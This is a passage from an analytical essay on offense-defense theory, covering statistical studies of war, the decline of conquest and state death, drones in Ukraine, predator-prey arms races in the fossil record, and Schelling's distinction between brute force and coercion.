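Lieber (2000), in *Grasping the Technological Peace*, questions whether technology has affected the risk of war as the theory predicts, examining four developments since 1850: railways, the revolution in artillery and small arms, the tank, and nuclear weapons. A common rule of thumb is that mobility helps attackers and firepower helps defenders. Lieber accepts that technology can occasionally favor attackers or defenders, but finds that perceptions of a technological balance have little effect on the likelihood of war.

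The rule that mobility favors attackers is hard to apply. Railways increased mobility, so they should have helped attackers, but Van Evera counts them as a major advantage for defenders. The value of tanks depended on doctrine, and Germany got much more out of them in 1940 than it could have by dividing them among the infantry.

Defenders of the theory can reply that it covers more than technology. Van Evera also includes geography, the loyalty of citizens and the behavior of neutral states. Prussia could defeat Austria in 1866 partly because Britain, France and Russia stayed out. Other powers also stayed out when Prussia fought France in 1870. Weapons had changed little by 1875, but that year Britain and Russia warned Germany against attacking France again, and there was no war.

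This reply protects the theory but weakens the case for spreading gentler values by inventing better defenses. If alliances can shift the offense-defense balance that far in five years, a new technology may matter less than whether neighboring states will help. Such help is a form of coordination, which a defensive advantage was supposed to make unnecessary.

Stephen Biddle, a scholar of military affairs, raises a related objection in *Military Power* (2004). He argues that how armies use their forces matters more than what they have. In March 1918 German troops broke through British lines on the western front, where armies with much the same weapons had been stalemated for years. In July 1944 a British armored attack in Normandy, Operation Goodwood, failed to break through a deep German defense despite a large superiority in tanks and aircraft. Biddle attributes much of these outcomes to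 cover, dispersal and close coordination between small units and supporting fire, which not all armies master.

Glaser and Kaufmann can account for this, because they assume both sides fight competently and treat differences in skill separately. An army that fights badly is then weak even where defense has the advantage. But this also means that a community can't judge its safety from its weapons alone. Two towns with identical walls can have very different chances if only one has trained its garrison, and a conqueror who thinks his army is unusually skilled may attack at a value of k that would deter an ordinary conqueror.

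### Counting wars

Gortzak, Haftel and Sweeney (2005), in *Offense-Defense Theory*, tested the theory statistically. They modeled changes over time in the number of wars in the international system and in the number of militarized disputes, in which states threaten or use force short of war. Their results cast doubt on the claims that shifts in the offense-defense balance have an important effect on these numbers and that the theory explains conflict better than its rivals do. Other theories of international relations had important explanatory power.

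This result is serious evidence against the strong form of the theory, in which the balance is the main determinant of war and peace. It is less damaging to the claim that some borders are safer than others, because a count for the whole system leaves out local differences, such as Britain having the sea around it while Prussia had open plains to the east. Part of Van Evera's evidence consists of such differences. We can also infer little from the result about what would happen at a far higher k, since the great powers of the past seldom had defenses that good. Still, the statistical models and Van Evera's table support different conclusions, and the models do not depend on one scholar's summary of eight eras.

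### Drones and the war in Ukraine

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its leaders appear to have expected a quick victory. Russian troops failed to take Kyiv and withdrew from the area around it within weeks, but they had taken a large area in the south and east, which they then fortified. In 2023 a Ukrainian counteroffensive failed to break through the minefields and trenches there. The advantage of defense protected the aggressor's early gains, as it had in France after 1914.

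Small drones then made advancing even harder, partly because they made it hard to concentrate forces in secret. Observation drones let both armies see troops and vehicles gathering well behind the front, and explosive drones costing hundreds of dollars could disable tanks costing millions. By 2025 soldiers on both sides often moved in groups of two or three, on foot or on motorcycles, through a strip of land many kilometers deep where drones could find and kill them. Seth Jones and Riley McCabe, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, estimated in June 2025 that Russian forces were advancing about 50 meters a day in areas such as Kharkiv.

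Surprise was still possible where the line was thin. In August 2024 Ukrainian troops crossed a weakly defended part of the border into Russia's Kursk region and took hundreds of square kilometers within weeks, though Russia later regained nearly all of it. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of a ten-point front implies that attacks can be difficult at most points and still be easy at a few.

High k did not prevent this war, because Russian leaders misjudged Ukraine's resistance before most of these drones were in use. It also didn't stop the fighting once the losses were clear. A high k increases an attacker's losses per kilometer, but it doesn't determine how many losses a ruler will accept, and Russia's rulers were willing to lose very large numbers of soldiers for small gains. A stalemate helped protect Ukraine but also left it with a grievance, because it couldn't retake its lost territory without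 heavy losses. Each side could also hope to exhaust the other, much as Britain and France hoped in 1939 that a long war would wear Germany down.

A country that has not yet been invaded may gain more from drones, because it has no lost territory to recover. In *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, Cogan and Panda consider Taiwan, which faces increasing pressure from China. They judge that drones could strengthen Taiwan's defense by raising an attacker's losses, complicating the attacker's supply lines and making the outcome less certain before a war begins. A leader who can't predict the result may be cautious, but may also be too hopeful. The advantage also depends on whether Taiwan can buy drones cheaply, adapt its military doctrine to them and keep producing them under pressure, because an army at war uses up thousands of them.

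## Have conquering states been selected against?

Selection depends on what conquering states end up with and on whether other states copy them. Counting wars isn't enough to show whether conquest benefits a state in the long run, because a ruler may lose many soldiers and keep the land, or win every battle for ten years and then lose the country.

### From many small states to a few large ones

The political scientist Shiping Tang argues that conquest eventually made further conquest harder. Tang (2010), in *Social evolution of international politics*, uses this idea to settle a dispute between two schools. Offensive realists hold that a state makes itself safest by expanding whenever it can, while defensive realists hold that expansion usually provokes more resistance than it is worth, so a sensible state protects what it has. Tang thinks each school is right about a different era. In the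 earlier era, states that expanded absorbed states that didn't. This left fewer and larger states, which were harder to conquer, until states that tried to expand were likely to lose. Tang's book, *The Social Evolution of International Politics* (2013), places the change between 1648 and 1945.

Europe did consolidate in this way. The historical sociologist Charles Tilly estimated that it had about 500 more or less independent political units in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. *War Did Make States* (Cederman, Galano Toro, Girardin and colleagues, 2023) combined records of conflicts with maps of borders from 1490 to 1790. It found strong evidence that war helped European states expand, at the level of the whole system, single states and pairs of states, but little support for a drastic Darwinian process driven by conquest alone. Scott Abramson, who compiled the border data, had given more weight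 to trade and economic conditions.

Nobody conquered the whole continent in those three centuries. Coalitions beat or wore down Louis XIV, Napoleon and the German governments of both world wars.

It is less clear that the size of states stopped Europe's would-be conquerors. When small states merge, attackers grow along with defenders. If every state becomes 20 times as large, an invader has 20 times the army to send against 20 times the garrison, and in the simplest model k stays the same. Consolidation does remove easy targets, because a large state that has absorbed its small neighbors has only other large states to attack. But it didn't prevent conquest in China, where seven major states remained in the third century BC and one of them, Qin, conquered the other six between 230 and 221 BC. Europe's would-be conquerors failed mainly because their opponents combined against them. Napoleon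 and Hitler each overran much of the continent first, so individual states often couldn't defend themselves alone.

The conquerors who lost everything had also attacked other great powers. Russia conquered territory as far as the Pacific, and the United States took Native American land as it moved west. Both still hold most of that land.

### What it takes to stay a great power

Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that competition selects among states much as a market selects among firms. States that look after their own security tend to survive, others decline or disappear, and the survivors' methods spread by imitation. Rendall's *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection* (2022) traces this reasoning to economists writing around 1950. When evidence accumulated that managers didn't make the calculations economic theory required, these economists replied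 that the calculations didn't matter, because firms that happened to do profitable things would survive. Stephen Enke compared such firms to houseflies that happen to be in a warm house on a cold night and are no cleverer than the flies dying outside.

Rendall objects that states survive too easily for selection to explain much. Norway, Niger and North Korea have all survived with very different policies. Sweden, Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands stopped competing as great powers and outlasted stronger states. Becoming a great power and remaining one is hard, however, and great powers do the most to shape international politics.

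Rendall therefore defines a state's fitness as its expected influence over international relations. The word "expected" excludes luck, just as a fast gazelle is fitter than a slow one even if a lion happens to catch the fast one. Influence differs from power because a state can leave its power unused, as the United States did between the world wars, and can have effects it never intended. Influence includes being copied. States occasionally reproduce by founding colonies that become great powers, though the United States is the only clear example. More often, other states imitate them. Nationalism helped Napoleonic France conquer half of Europe, and Germany copied French nationalism and then eclipsed France.

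By this definition Prussia was fitter than Sweden, although Sweden was safer. Sweden gave up its empire and had three fairly quiet centuries. Prussia became very influential through repeated struggles, but Germany then tried twice to dominate Europe and was partitioned. During a crisis over Morocco in 1911, the German general Helmuth von Moltke the Younger complained that if Germany backed down, it could make money in peace and "develop into ninnies". Rendall thinks attitudes like this helped Prussia rise. A sincere belief in a holy war or a national mission can also help a state rise.

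Rendall compares great-power politics to the high-stakes tables at Monte Carlo. Most players lose money, but nobody gets a seat without betting heavily. Similarly, reckless states can do badly on average, yet some can still become great powers.

In a simple model, 128 states start at equal size. Half never start a war. The other half start three each, and every war either doubles the aggressor's size, through conquest of peoples outside the group, or destroys it. If aggressors win half their wars, eight survive on average, each eight times its original size, and their combined size equals that of the 64 cautious states. If better defenses cut the chance of winning to one in four, only one aggressor survives on average, and the aggressors' share falls from half to about 11 percent. Selection has then worked strongly against aggressors, but the largest state is still one of them nearly two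 times in three. If the chance of winning falls to one in ten, the largest state is an aggressor only about 6 percent of the time.

So Tang can be right that conquest became a losing policy while Rendall is right that the leading states are unusually aggressive. Even if defenses make conquerors lose more than they gain on average, some may still gain enough to become leading states.

Expected influence is an imperfect measure for the argument about values, however, because a state's influence doesn't always spread its values. Nazi Germany had enormous influence, but much of it turned other countries against what it stood for. Rendall partly accounts for this by distinguishing the short run from the long run. Extreme nationalism made Germany and Japan more influential in the 1930s and then led to their defeat. Sweden's quiet centuries are good evidence that gentler values can survive among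 ruthless ones, but much weaker evidence that such values will determine the world's future.

### Competition inside states

Rulers also have to survive competition at home, and the traits that help a state against its rivals may not help a politician. Biologists call this multilevel selection. For example, a firm does well if its employees work long hours for low pay and never leave for a competitor, but each employee may do better by being less devoted. Whether devotion spreads depends on whether competition is stronger between firms or within them. Rendall criticizes Waltz for overlooking competition within states.

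Nationalism is the main historical example. After Napoleon's defeat, Europe's monarchs knew that nationalism strengthened armies, but it also threatened their rule, so they sidelined politicians who appealed to it. By the late nineteenth century, governments had learned to use nationalism for their own ends. It then brought them success at home and abroad, and intense rivalry followed.

Democratic voters, by contrast, tend to reward cautious leaders, because most voters care more about keeping what they have than about gaining more, and they fund wars with their taxes and die in them. This also helps Rendall explain why states so often join coalitions against an aggressor, even when siding with the aggressor might bring them more influence.

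Rendall argues that democracies can survive competition with more aggressive states even if they pass up wars that would increase their influence. The comparison is to worker-managed firms, which seem to put more weight on keeping jobs than on maximizing profit. Many of these firms still last for decades against ordinary competitors. One likely reason is that workers who share the earnings have more reason to work well and need less supervision. Similarly, the Soviet Union tried harder than the Western democracies to expand its influence, but it had a smaller economy to do it with.

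If this is right, growth can protect a gentle society that has only ordinary defenses, but less dependably than a wall, because free societies must remain more productive than their rivals. Competition at home doesn't always favor peace either. Altman and Lee (2022) argue in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate* that many seizures of small territories since 1945 stem from the career incentives of military officers, who may gain from a bold seizure even when their country doesn't.

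### How many states have died

The political scientist Tanisha Fazal uses "state death" to mean a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. Fazal (2022) reports in *The Return of Conquest?* that one state disappeared every three years on average between 1816 and 1945, or about 43 in all. About a quarter of all states died violently in that period. The world now has roughly three times as many states, so at the same risk per state it would lose about one a year. But Fazal (2004) found in *State Death in the International System* that violent state death virtually ceased after 1945.

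The states that died shared few traits that selection could have acted on. Fazal found only a weak relationship between a state's power and its survival. Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were much more likely to die. Poland, which disappeared in 1795 after Austria, Prussia and Russia divided it, would have had the same neighbors whatever its government's values. This fits Rendall's complaint that a state's survival is weak evidence of the quality of its policies.

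Tang's dates also look too early by this measure. If conquest had been getting steadily harder since 1648, state deaths would probably have become rare well before 1945. But they continued until then and stopped fairly abruptly, which suggests a cause from around 1945. Tang could reply that conquerors kept taking weak states long after they could no longer dominate strong ones.

The number of people affected fell even more sharply. The Economist calculated in 2022 that conquest put perhaps 1 percent of the world's population under new rulers in a typical decade between 1850 and 1940. In the 40 years before 2022, excluding Ukraine, the figure was fewer than 100,000 people, or about 0.001 percent.

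Using new data on attempted conquests, Altman (2020) found in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* that attempts to take part of a state remained far more common after 1945 than earlier studies had recognized. Dan Altman has since collected 175 attempts from 1918 to 2024, or about 1.6 a year, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice of the book *Taking Territory*. Before 1945, attackers often started a war and then tried to occupy a large area, but now they more often seize a small area and try to avoid a war.

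Conquering states increasingly choose places with few inhabitants and no garrison, where a high k doesn't help the defender and the owner may not think the land worth fighting for. In Altman's view, states since 1945 have been constrained from aggression likely to cause a war, not from changing borders by force as such.

### Why large conquests became rare

In the model of the town and the raider, attacking stops paying when k × d reaches V, where d is the defender's spending and V is the value of what the attacker would take. A real conqueror must also pay to hold what it has taken, at a cost H, and may expect a punishment from other states, P. Conquest then stops paying when

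k × d + H + P ≥ V

Suppose that V is 100, k is 2 and d is 20. Breaking in costs k × d, or 40, so the conqueror gains 60. If holding the territory costs 35 and the expected punishment is 25, the gain disappears, even though k is still 2. The main explanations for the decline of conquest concern different parts of this calculation.

Trade lowers V. A country that can buy its neighbor's oil and sell in its neighbor's markets has less reason to invade. Much of a rich country's wealth also now lies in the skills of its people, who may flee or refuse to work for an occupier. This can't be the whole explanation, since extensive trade didn't prevent the First World War. Rulers may also want something other than wealth. In *The Past and Future of War*, Richard Ned Lebow examined wars since 1648 and concluded that rising and dominant powers fought for standing far more often than for security or material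 gain. He expects such wars to become rare because war no longer serves these motives well, which he attributes to changes in ideas.

Nationalism raises H. About half of the states that have died violently since 1816 later came back, and Fazal identifies nationalist resistance as an important predictor of their return. In Afghanistan, the United States and its allies controlled the skies but left in 2021 without defeating the Taliban. But H also depends on what an occupier is willing to do. The Economist cites the political scientist Peter Liberman on Japan, which seized Taiwan, Korea and Manchuria between 1895 and 1931 and used enormous brutality to run them as a profitable empire. Popular resistance is therefore most effective at deterring occupiers who are unwilling to commit massacres, and H may be lowest for the most ruthless conquerors.

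Outside punishment raises P. Fazal gives the largest role to a norm against conquest, which the United Nations Charter helped establish and which states have sometimes enforced. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, a coalition of 35 countries drove it out. Most of the evidence that the norm suppressed conquest or war doesn't hold up against Altman's newer data, and Altman regards the change in conquest as a result of war's decline, not its cause. *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States*, a 2025 book chapter, covers only the developing world and fails to reproduce the finding that sovereign states became safer after 1945. It finds that only "territorial contenders" became safer, although a norm between sovereign states shouldn't directly protect them. The norm's date is also disputed. *Territorial Integrity as an Etiquette of Thieves* (Goettlich 2025) looks for restraint about conquest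 among nineteenth-century imperial powers.

Nuclear weapons also raise P, and they arrived at the right time. They may well explain why great powers stopped fighting one another directly. But most states have no nuclear weapons, and many of these have survived without a nuclear ally.

State size explains least about the period since 1945. Decolonization created dozens of small, weak states, which should have brought back the easy targets that earlier consolidation had removed, but large states mostly did not annex them. Tang's mechanism can't explain the survival of states such as Kuwait's smaller neighbors, though it may help explain why no state gained control of Europe.

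Defensive advantages therefore explain only a modest part of the decline in conquest. They explain the most where a population can make itself ungovernable with few resources. This counts as defense because guerrillas can keep an invader from controlling the country long after the regular army has lost. There is much less evidence that better fortifications or weapons caused the decline. Kuwait's army couldn't stop Iraq in 1990, and other countries' armies restored the state. James Fearon's *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* accepts that distance and nuclear weapons favor defense, but finds that war was less frequent when military technology and organization gave offense a larger advantage, especially in the nineteenth century.

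The security that many weak states have enjoyed since 1945 could therefore disappear faster than the security provided by mountains or well-kept walls. Fazal notes that Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, could concentrate on enriching himself partly because he didn't need a strong army to protect the country's borders. A state in that position has neglected its own defenses and depends on other states' willingness to punish an invader. RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (March 2025) described the norm against conquest as already crumbling and warned that other powers might be more tempted to attempt conquest if Russia kept part of Ukraine.

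## What does the contest between predators and prey show?

Animals have been attacking and defending for more than 500 million years, without norms against conquest or allies pledged to punish invaders. Their history is therefore the longest record of what happens when defenses improve. The Hawk-Dove game describes rivals who want the same resource, but a predator wants to eat its prey, so the two can't settle by sharing.

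### Shells, claws and drill holes

The main theory of this record is escalation, the hypothesis that enemies (competitors, predators and disease agents) drive much of adaptive evolution (Vermeij 2005, *The Jurassic and Its Place in the History of Escalation*). A species and its enemy need not respond to each other equally. For example, crabs may push snails to evolve thicker shells, while crabs evolve mostly in response to the larger animals that eat them.

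The idea began in the tropical Pacific in 1968 with shells that were hard to clean. Vermeij recalls in *A Historical Conspiracy* that many snails had withdrawn so far behind narrow openings that even a needle couldn't get them out. Other shells had rigid doors, thick ribs or slippery surfaces. After watching the local predators, Vermeij concluded that these features often stopped or slowed animals that crush, drill or swallow shells. The best-armored snails also lived among the best-armed predators. According to *A bottom-up perspective on ecosystem change in Mesozoic oceans*, predatory crabs have stronger claws in the tropical Indo-Pacific than in the western Atlantic, and the snails there have thicker shells.

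Vermeij then found a similar difference over time. Slippery surfaces and long, narrow openings were absent from fossil shells more than 200 million years old. Loosely coiled shells, which break easily, were the norm in tropical seas before about 250 million years ago. Today they occur mainly where shell-breaking predators are rare.

Some fossils preserve evidence of individual attacks. A snail that survives a crab's bite repairs its shell and keeps a scar, but an increase in scars could mean more attacks or more survivors. Predators that drill through shells leave holes, which are easier to interpret. *Increase in predator-prey size ratios throughout the Phanerozoic history of marine ecosystems* (Klompmaker, Kowalewski and colleagues, 2017) compared 556 measurements of living drillers with the holes they made and confirmed that bigger predators make bigger holes. It also analyzed 6,943 drilled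 fossil shells. The median hole grew from 0.35 millimeters across in the Ordovician period, over 440 million years ago, to 3.25 millimeters in the past few million years. The drilled shells stayed about the same size, so the share of the shell's area that the hole took up rose 67-fold.

Predators therefore grew much larger relative to their prey. Prey didn't grow in response, but more of them moved about or burrowed. Why the predators grew is less certain. Klompmaker and colleagues suggest that food became more plentiful and nutritious, partly because mollusks replaced brachiopods, which look like clams but contain less flesh. They also suggest that predators increasingly ate one another. Neither explanation requires that predators evolved better drills in response to better armor.

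The timing also varies between groups. *An asynchronous Mesozoic marine revolution* (Petsios, Portell and colleagues, 2021) found that drilling attacks on sea urchins increased only in the Eocene, which began about 56 million years ago, long after the increase in attacks on mollusks. The paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould objected more broadly that mass extinctions and chance matter too much for the history of life to have any such direction. Vermeij replies that catastrophes are rare and brief while competition never stops, and that the trends resumed after each extinction. There is strong evidence that weapons and armor both increased, but weaker evidence that each caused the other.

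### Running for life or for dinner

Vermeij (2002), in *Evolution in the Consumer Age*, judges that predators have had the advantage over prey in the long run, especially in speed, force and the senses. Prey have done better only in passive defenses (armor, toxins and large size).

The life-dinner principle, which the biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs proposed in 1979, gives a reason to expect prey to stay ahead of predators. A rabbit that loses a chase dies, while a fox that loses one only misses a meal, so selection should improve escape faster than it improves hunting. If the principle carried over to people, defenders would usually adapt faster than raiders.

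McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, put the principle into equations and found that other factors easily override it. For example, a chase may threaten a rabbit's life, but most rabbits may seldom be chased. Their first model compares the share of prey deaths caused by the predator with the share of predator deaths caused by hunger. The species with the larger share is under stronger selection.

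Suppose each predator kills five prey a year, and other causes kill prey at a rate of 0.45 a year. If there are 100 prey for every predator, predators kill prey at a rate of 0.05 a year, which is 10 percent of prey deaths. If hunger causes 30 percent of predator deaths, selection for better hunting is three times as strong as selection for better escape. With only ten prey for every predator, predation causes 53 percent of prey deaths, and selection for better escape is stronger. Dawkins later named this effect of numbers the rare-enemy principle.

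In a second model, both species evolve their running speed. When predators are rare enough, they become so fast that almost every attack succeeds. Prey can get ahead, but never so far that almost every attack fails, because predators that fail very often are under strong selection to improve. The model keeps both populations at a fixed size, so it can't show whether better defenses would starve the predators to extinction. It still adds to the earlier worry about communities that neglect their walls when aggressors become rare, because the few remaining aggressors may be improving quickly at the same time.

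### Newts and snakes

Newts of the genus *Taricha*, on the Pacific coast of North America, have skin containing tetrodotoxin, a poison that blocks signals in nerves and muscles. The most toxic newts have about 14 milligrams, enough to kill 10 to 20 people. Common garter snakes in many places eat them anyway, because the snakes have altered sodium channels, the proteins that the poison blocks. However, resistant snakes crawl more slowly.

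*Phenotypic Mismatches Reveal Escape from Arms-Race Coevolution* (Hanifin, Brodie and Brodie, 2008) compares the toxin measured in 383 newts from 28 sites between British Columbia and southern California with the resistance of the local snakes. Earlier researchers had measured that resistance by timing snakes on a track before and after a dose of the toxin. A snake slowed to less than 15 percent of its normal speed can't finish its meal, and the newt escapes. A snake that keeps more than 85 percent of its speed is effectively unharmed. Between these limits, a little more toxin or resistance can change the outcome, so each species can still exert selection on the other.

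| Number of sites | Newts | Snakes | Likely history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | From weakly to extremely toxic | Roughly matched to the newts | The arms race may still be going on |
| 4 | Moderately to highly toxic | The most resistant known | The snakes escaped from the arms race |
| 6 | Little or no toxin | Low resistance, close to that of their ancestors | The arms race probably never began |
| 0 | Too toxic for any local snake | Unable to eat the newts | None found |

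The snakes were ahead at ten sites and the newts at none, which appears to contradict the life-dinner principle. Hanifin and colleagues suggest that the principle may reverse when prey are deadly, because the predator then risks its life too. Genetics may also have helped the snakes. At Willow Creek, California, a change to a single amino acid in a protein produced the snakes' extreme resistance.

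Later work suggests that the snakes may have adapted to the newts more than the newts have adapted to the snakes. Hague, Stokes and colleagues (2020), in *The geographic mosaic of arms race coevolution*, studied nine sites in Washington and Oregon where the newts' toxin levels and the snakes' resistance were roughly matched. The snakes had clearly adapted to the local newts, but genetic differences between newt populations predicted toxin levels better than the snakes' resistance did. The newts' defenses may therefore reflect their ancestry more than predation by local snakes.

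The toxin can still kill most predators, so k is enormous for them but close to zero for a resistant snake. A defense that excludes nearly all predators also leaves more food for any that overcome it. Better defense changed which predators succeed without ending predation.

### When the predators are gone

Animals can also lose defenses. After the last ice age, small fish called sticklebacks spread from the sea into new lakes and streams, where they repeatedly lost most of their bony plates. Marine sticklebacks typically have 32 or more plates along each side, while freshwater ones usually have no more than seven, according to *A recurrent regulatory change underlying altered expression and Wnt response*.

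Freshwater sticklebacks lost their armor plates even though they have predators. The plates protect against birds and larger fish, and *Molecular mechanisms of Eda‐mediated adaptation to freshwater in threespine stickleback* describes the reason for the loss as still unclear. One hypothesis in *Ontogeny of escape response and body shape in threespine stickleback* is that fresh water offers more places to hide, so escaping before capture matters more than surviving a bite. If lighter armor makes a fish more agile, the sticklebacks may have exchanged some protection from bites for a better chance of escape.

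Island birds are a clearer case. *Rapid loss of flight in the Aldabra white-throated rail* explains that birds in 26 families have lost the ability to fly, and that islands without native predators were important in that change. More than a quarter of living rail species are flightless. Even island birds that still fly tend to have smaller flight muscles and to put more of their growth into their legs, according to *Convergent morphological responses to loss of flight in rails*. Birds also fly to find food and new territory, so predators aren't the only influence on flight. But when people reached the islands and brought predators with them, the flightlessness that had evolved in the absence of predators contributed to many extinctions.

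### From animals to societies and machines

Living things compete whenever they want the same scarce resource in the same place. The competitor with more power (energy used per unit of time) usually gets more of the resource, and then has a disproportionate influence on the conditions everyone else lives under. Vermeij (2019) argues that power has risen in steps over the history of life through both competition and cooperation. Vermeij thinks similar principles apply to human history, in which the weapons of successive empires became more potent as people used more food, fuel and building materials.

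In this account, weak competitors survive and vastly outnumber strong ones, but many live where resources and enemies are both scarce, such as caves and the deep sea. Some brachiopods once built tropical reefs, but today's species live mainly in cold or hidden places. A gentle society could likewise survive where no powerful rival wants to go, but defense-dominant technology was supposed to let it keep land that others want.

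Vermeij also used escalation to criticize missile defense, arguing that weapons inevitably escalate and so can't provide absolute security (recounted in Sagarin, Blumstein and Dietl, 2016). This is a fair warning against trusting any one defense forever, but a defense doesn't need to be absolute to deter a raider who wants gain.

Human aggressors usually have better alternatives to attacking than predators do. Suppose a raider needs 3 units of food a year to live and could get 10 by farming. The raider is better off farming once raiding yields less than 10. A predator with the same needs that can only digest meat has to keep hunting even if hunting yields only 4. So a defense that would only leave a predator hungry can lead a raider to switch to farming. Defense that takes few resources can therefore reduce aggression more easily among people than among animals. But a deterred raider survives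 and remains just as greedy, whereas a predator that starves has no more offspring.

Unlike the snakes at Willow Creek, which depended on a chance mutation, people can also look for improvements on purpose, by searching for a weakness or copying a rival's solution. This speeds up both sides. When insurgents in Iraq began using improvised bombs, American soldiers fixed scrap metal to their vehicles, years before the military supplied better-armored ones. Sagarin and colleagues also cite a study by the political scientist Dominic Johnson, who found that the insurgents had several traits that favored faster adaptation than the coalition's.

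Competing AI systems would be even less like newts and snakes. A developer can copy a successful system exactly, and a defender can install the same repair on many machines, but a newt can't copy a stronger toxin from another newt. The slow pace of the fossil record is therefore a poor guide to how long an advantage in attack or defense would last among AI systems. Sagarin and colleagues suggest that computer security, which they describe as relying on fairly static firewalls, might benefit from evolutionary ideas, but they admit that it is hard to find a case where anyone set out to solve a security problem with those ideas.

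Natural selection can't maintain defenses that haven't been needed for a long time. Foresight should help people do so, but in practice they often fail. After the Boxing Day tsunami, residents of some of the worst-hit areas soon dismantled their new warning systems because there were so many false alarms.

Finally, people can defend one another by agreement. Some animals cooperate against predators, as when marmots give alarm calls and learn which callers to trust. But snails and clams can't form an alliance against crabs the way European states did against Napoleon. Agreement can serve aggressors equally well, as it did when Austria, Prussia and Russia divided Poland. Vermeij ranks cooperation as perhaps the most important way for organisms to become better competitors, and gives dogs that hunt in groups as one example.

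## Does protection from conquest also protect against destruction and threats?

A crab gains from attacking a snail only if it gets at the meat inside the shell. Human attackers can take control of a resource, destroy it, or threaten to destroy it and accept payment to leave it alone. So far, k has mostly measured how difficult it is to take control. A technology can make that very difficult while destruction and threats remain easy.

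The economist Thomas Schelling takes an example from Herodotus. Athenian exiles and their Spartan allies were besieging the tyrant Hippias on the Acropolis. The position was strong and Hippias had plenty of food and drink, so the besiegers would soon have given up. Then they caught the defenders' children, who were on their way out of the country to safety. Hippias agreed to leave Attica within five days to get the children back, even though nobody had breached the walls.

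Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, distinguishes brute force from coercion. Brute force is used to overcome the enemy's strength, so a strong enough defender can stop it. Coercion exploits what the enemy wants and fears. A victim's ability to retaliate may make the attacker hesitate, but it doesn't reduce the victim's own suffering. Coercion also requires a bargain, in which the victim knows what the attacker wants and believes that giving it up will prevent the harm.

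The town in the earlier example is worth 100 and has spent 10 on walls, with k at 10. Suppose an attacker outside the walls can set a fire that costs 5 and does 60 in damage.

| Attacker's aim | Cost to the attacker | Gain to the attacker | Loss to the town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 100 | At most 100 | Everything |
| Destruction | 5 | Nothing | 60 |
| A concession of 20 | 5, but only if the town refuses | 20 if the town pays | 20 if it pays, 60 if it refuses and the attacker sets the fire |

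The walls make conquest pointless, but they don't change the other two rows. The assumption that setting the fire takes little effort is realistic. Schelling observes, in a preface reprinted in the blog post *The power to hurt is a kind of bargaining power* (2026), that anyone with a box of matches can burn down in an hour a house that took years of labor to build.

### Harm without victory

For most of history, protection from conquest also gave people some protection from destruction and threats. An attacker usually had to defeat the defending army before reaching the people behind it. Schelling calls military victory "the price of admission" to violence against civilians. In the First World War, for example, German soldiers couldn't threaten French civilians with bayonets until they had broken through the Allied lines.

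Strong powers could sometimes skip that stage against weak ones. British aircraft bombed Arabian tribesmen in the 1920s and 1930s to force them to submit. Between equal powers, the technology wasn't good enough. Germany's V-2 rockets flew over every Allied defense and hit London, but they carried too little explosive to make Britain give in.

Nuclear warheads removed this limit. Schelling thinks they are new because a country can use them to do such harm quickly and without winning first, not because of the number of people they can kill. By August 1945 the United States could probably have exterminated the population of Japan without them. When Schelling was writing in the 1960s, nobody doubted that the Soviet Union could destroy buildings and people in Hawaii, although nobody believed it could capture the islands.

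The political scientist Glenn Snyder supplied the usual terms for the two ways of discouraging an attack. In Snyder (1961), *Deterrence and Defense*, deterrence by denial means convincing an attacker that it will fail, and deterrence by punishment means convincing it that it will suffer more than it can gain. A wall, for example, deters by denial. According to Kirkus Reviews, Snyder pointed out that the same weapons once both deterred attacks and fought them off, until long-range bombers and then nuclear weapons separated the two functions. In the formula for when conquest stops being worthwhile, k × d + H + P ≥ V, denial raises k × d and punishment raises P.

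### Why some scholars call nuclear weapons defensive

Jervis accepted that no defense against nuclear weapons was possible, but argued that they had much the same effects as a strong advantage for the defense. They made security cheap, since in the 1970s the United States spent less than one percent of its national income on deterring a direct attack. Two rivals could both be secure if each had a second-strike capability, meaning weapons that could survive a surprise attack and be used to retaliate. If one side spent heavily on ways to destroy the other's weapons, the other could restore its security for much less. Since neither side could expect to disarm the other, neither had a reason to strike first in a crisis. Van Evera likewise rated the decades after 1945 as favoring defenders.

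This usage makes sense if the question is whether states will try to conquer one another, but it obscures the fact that a wall still works when an attacker misjudges it, while a nuclear arsenal can only kill more people once deterrence fails. Schelling writes that the deaths of a hundred million people in retaliation would be useless for stopping a Soviet attack.

A state can retaliate with nuclear weapons only if enough of them survive a first strike. Schelling compares two nuclear powers with vulnerable weapons to gunfighters in a Western town, where either can kill the other and the faster one survives. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* cites several studies that found states constantly trying to undermine the survival of their rivals' forces. Governments would have had little reason to compete this way if second-strike forces had been as secure as Jervis thought.

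A more important difference for the argument about values is that a wall can protect anyone, however gentle, while deterrence by punishment protects only those whom an attacker believes capable of killing millions of civilians in revenge. Schelling's *The Art of Commitment* argues that a threat can work even if carrying it out would badly hurt the threatener, as long as the other side believes it. A community known to be too kind to retaliate would get no protection from its bombs. It could try to look more ruthless than it is, or hand the decision to people or machines that would retaliate, but either would give up some of the gentleness that the weapons were meant to protect.

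### The arithmetic of a threat

Suppose the attacker demands 20 from the town and always sets the fire if the town refuses. If q is the chance that the town yields, the attacker's average gain is

20q − 5(1 − q)

This is positive when q is greater than 5/25, or one in five. More generally, a demand of D backed by harm that costs c to carry out pays when

q > c/(D + c)

The attacker gains as much from the threat when the ratio k is 1,000 as when it is 2, because the attacker never tries to invade.

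Paying would cost the town 20 and the fire would cost it 60, so the town should pay if it thinks the attacker is more than one-third likely to carry out the threat. But once the town has refused, setting the fire would cost the attacker 5 and gain it nothing. An attacker who cares only about gain would therefore not set the fire, and a town that knows this can safely refuse.

Attackers have ways around this problem. An attacker who plans to threaten many towns can burn the first that refuses and expect to recover the 5 from the next. Schelling's example is a Persian commander, described by Xenophon, who burned some villages and then sent prisoners into the hills to tell the other inhabitants that theirs would be next. An attacker can also claim to have lost control. Hitler warned the Austrian chancellor, Kurt Schuschnigg, that once German forces had crossed the border, not even Hitler could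 stop their vengeance.

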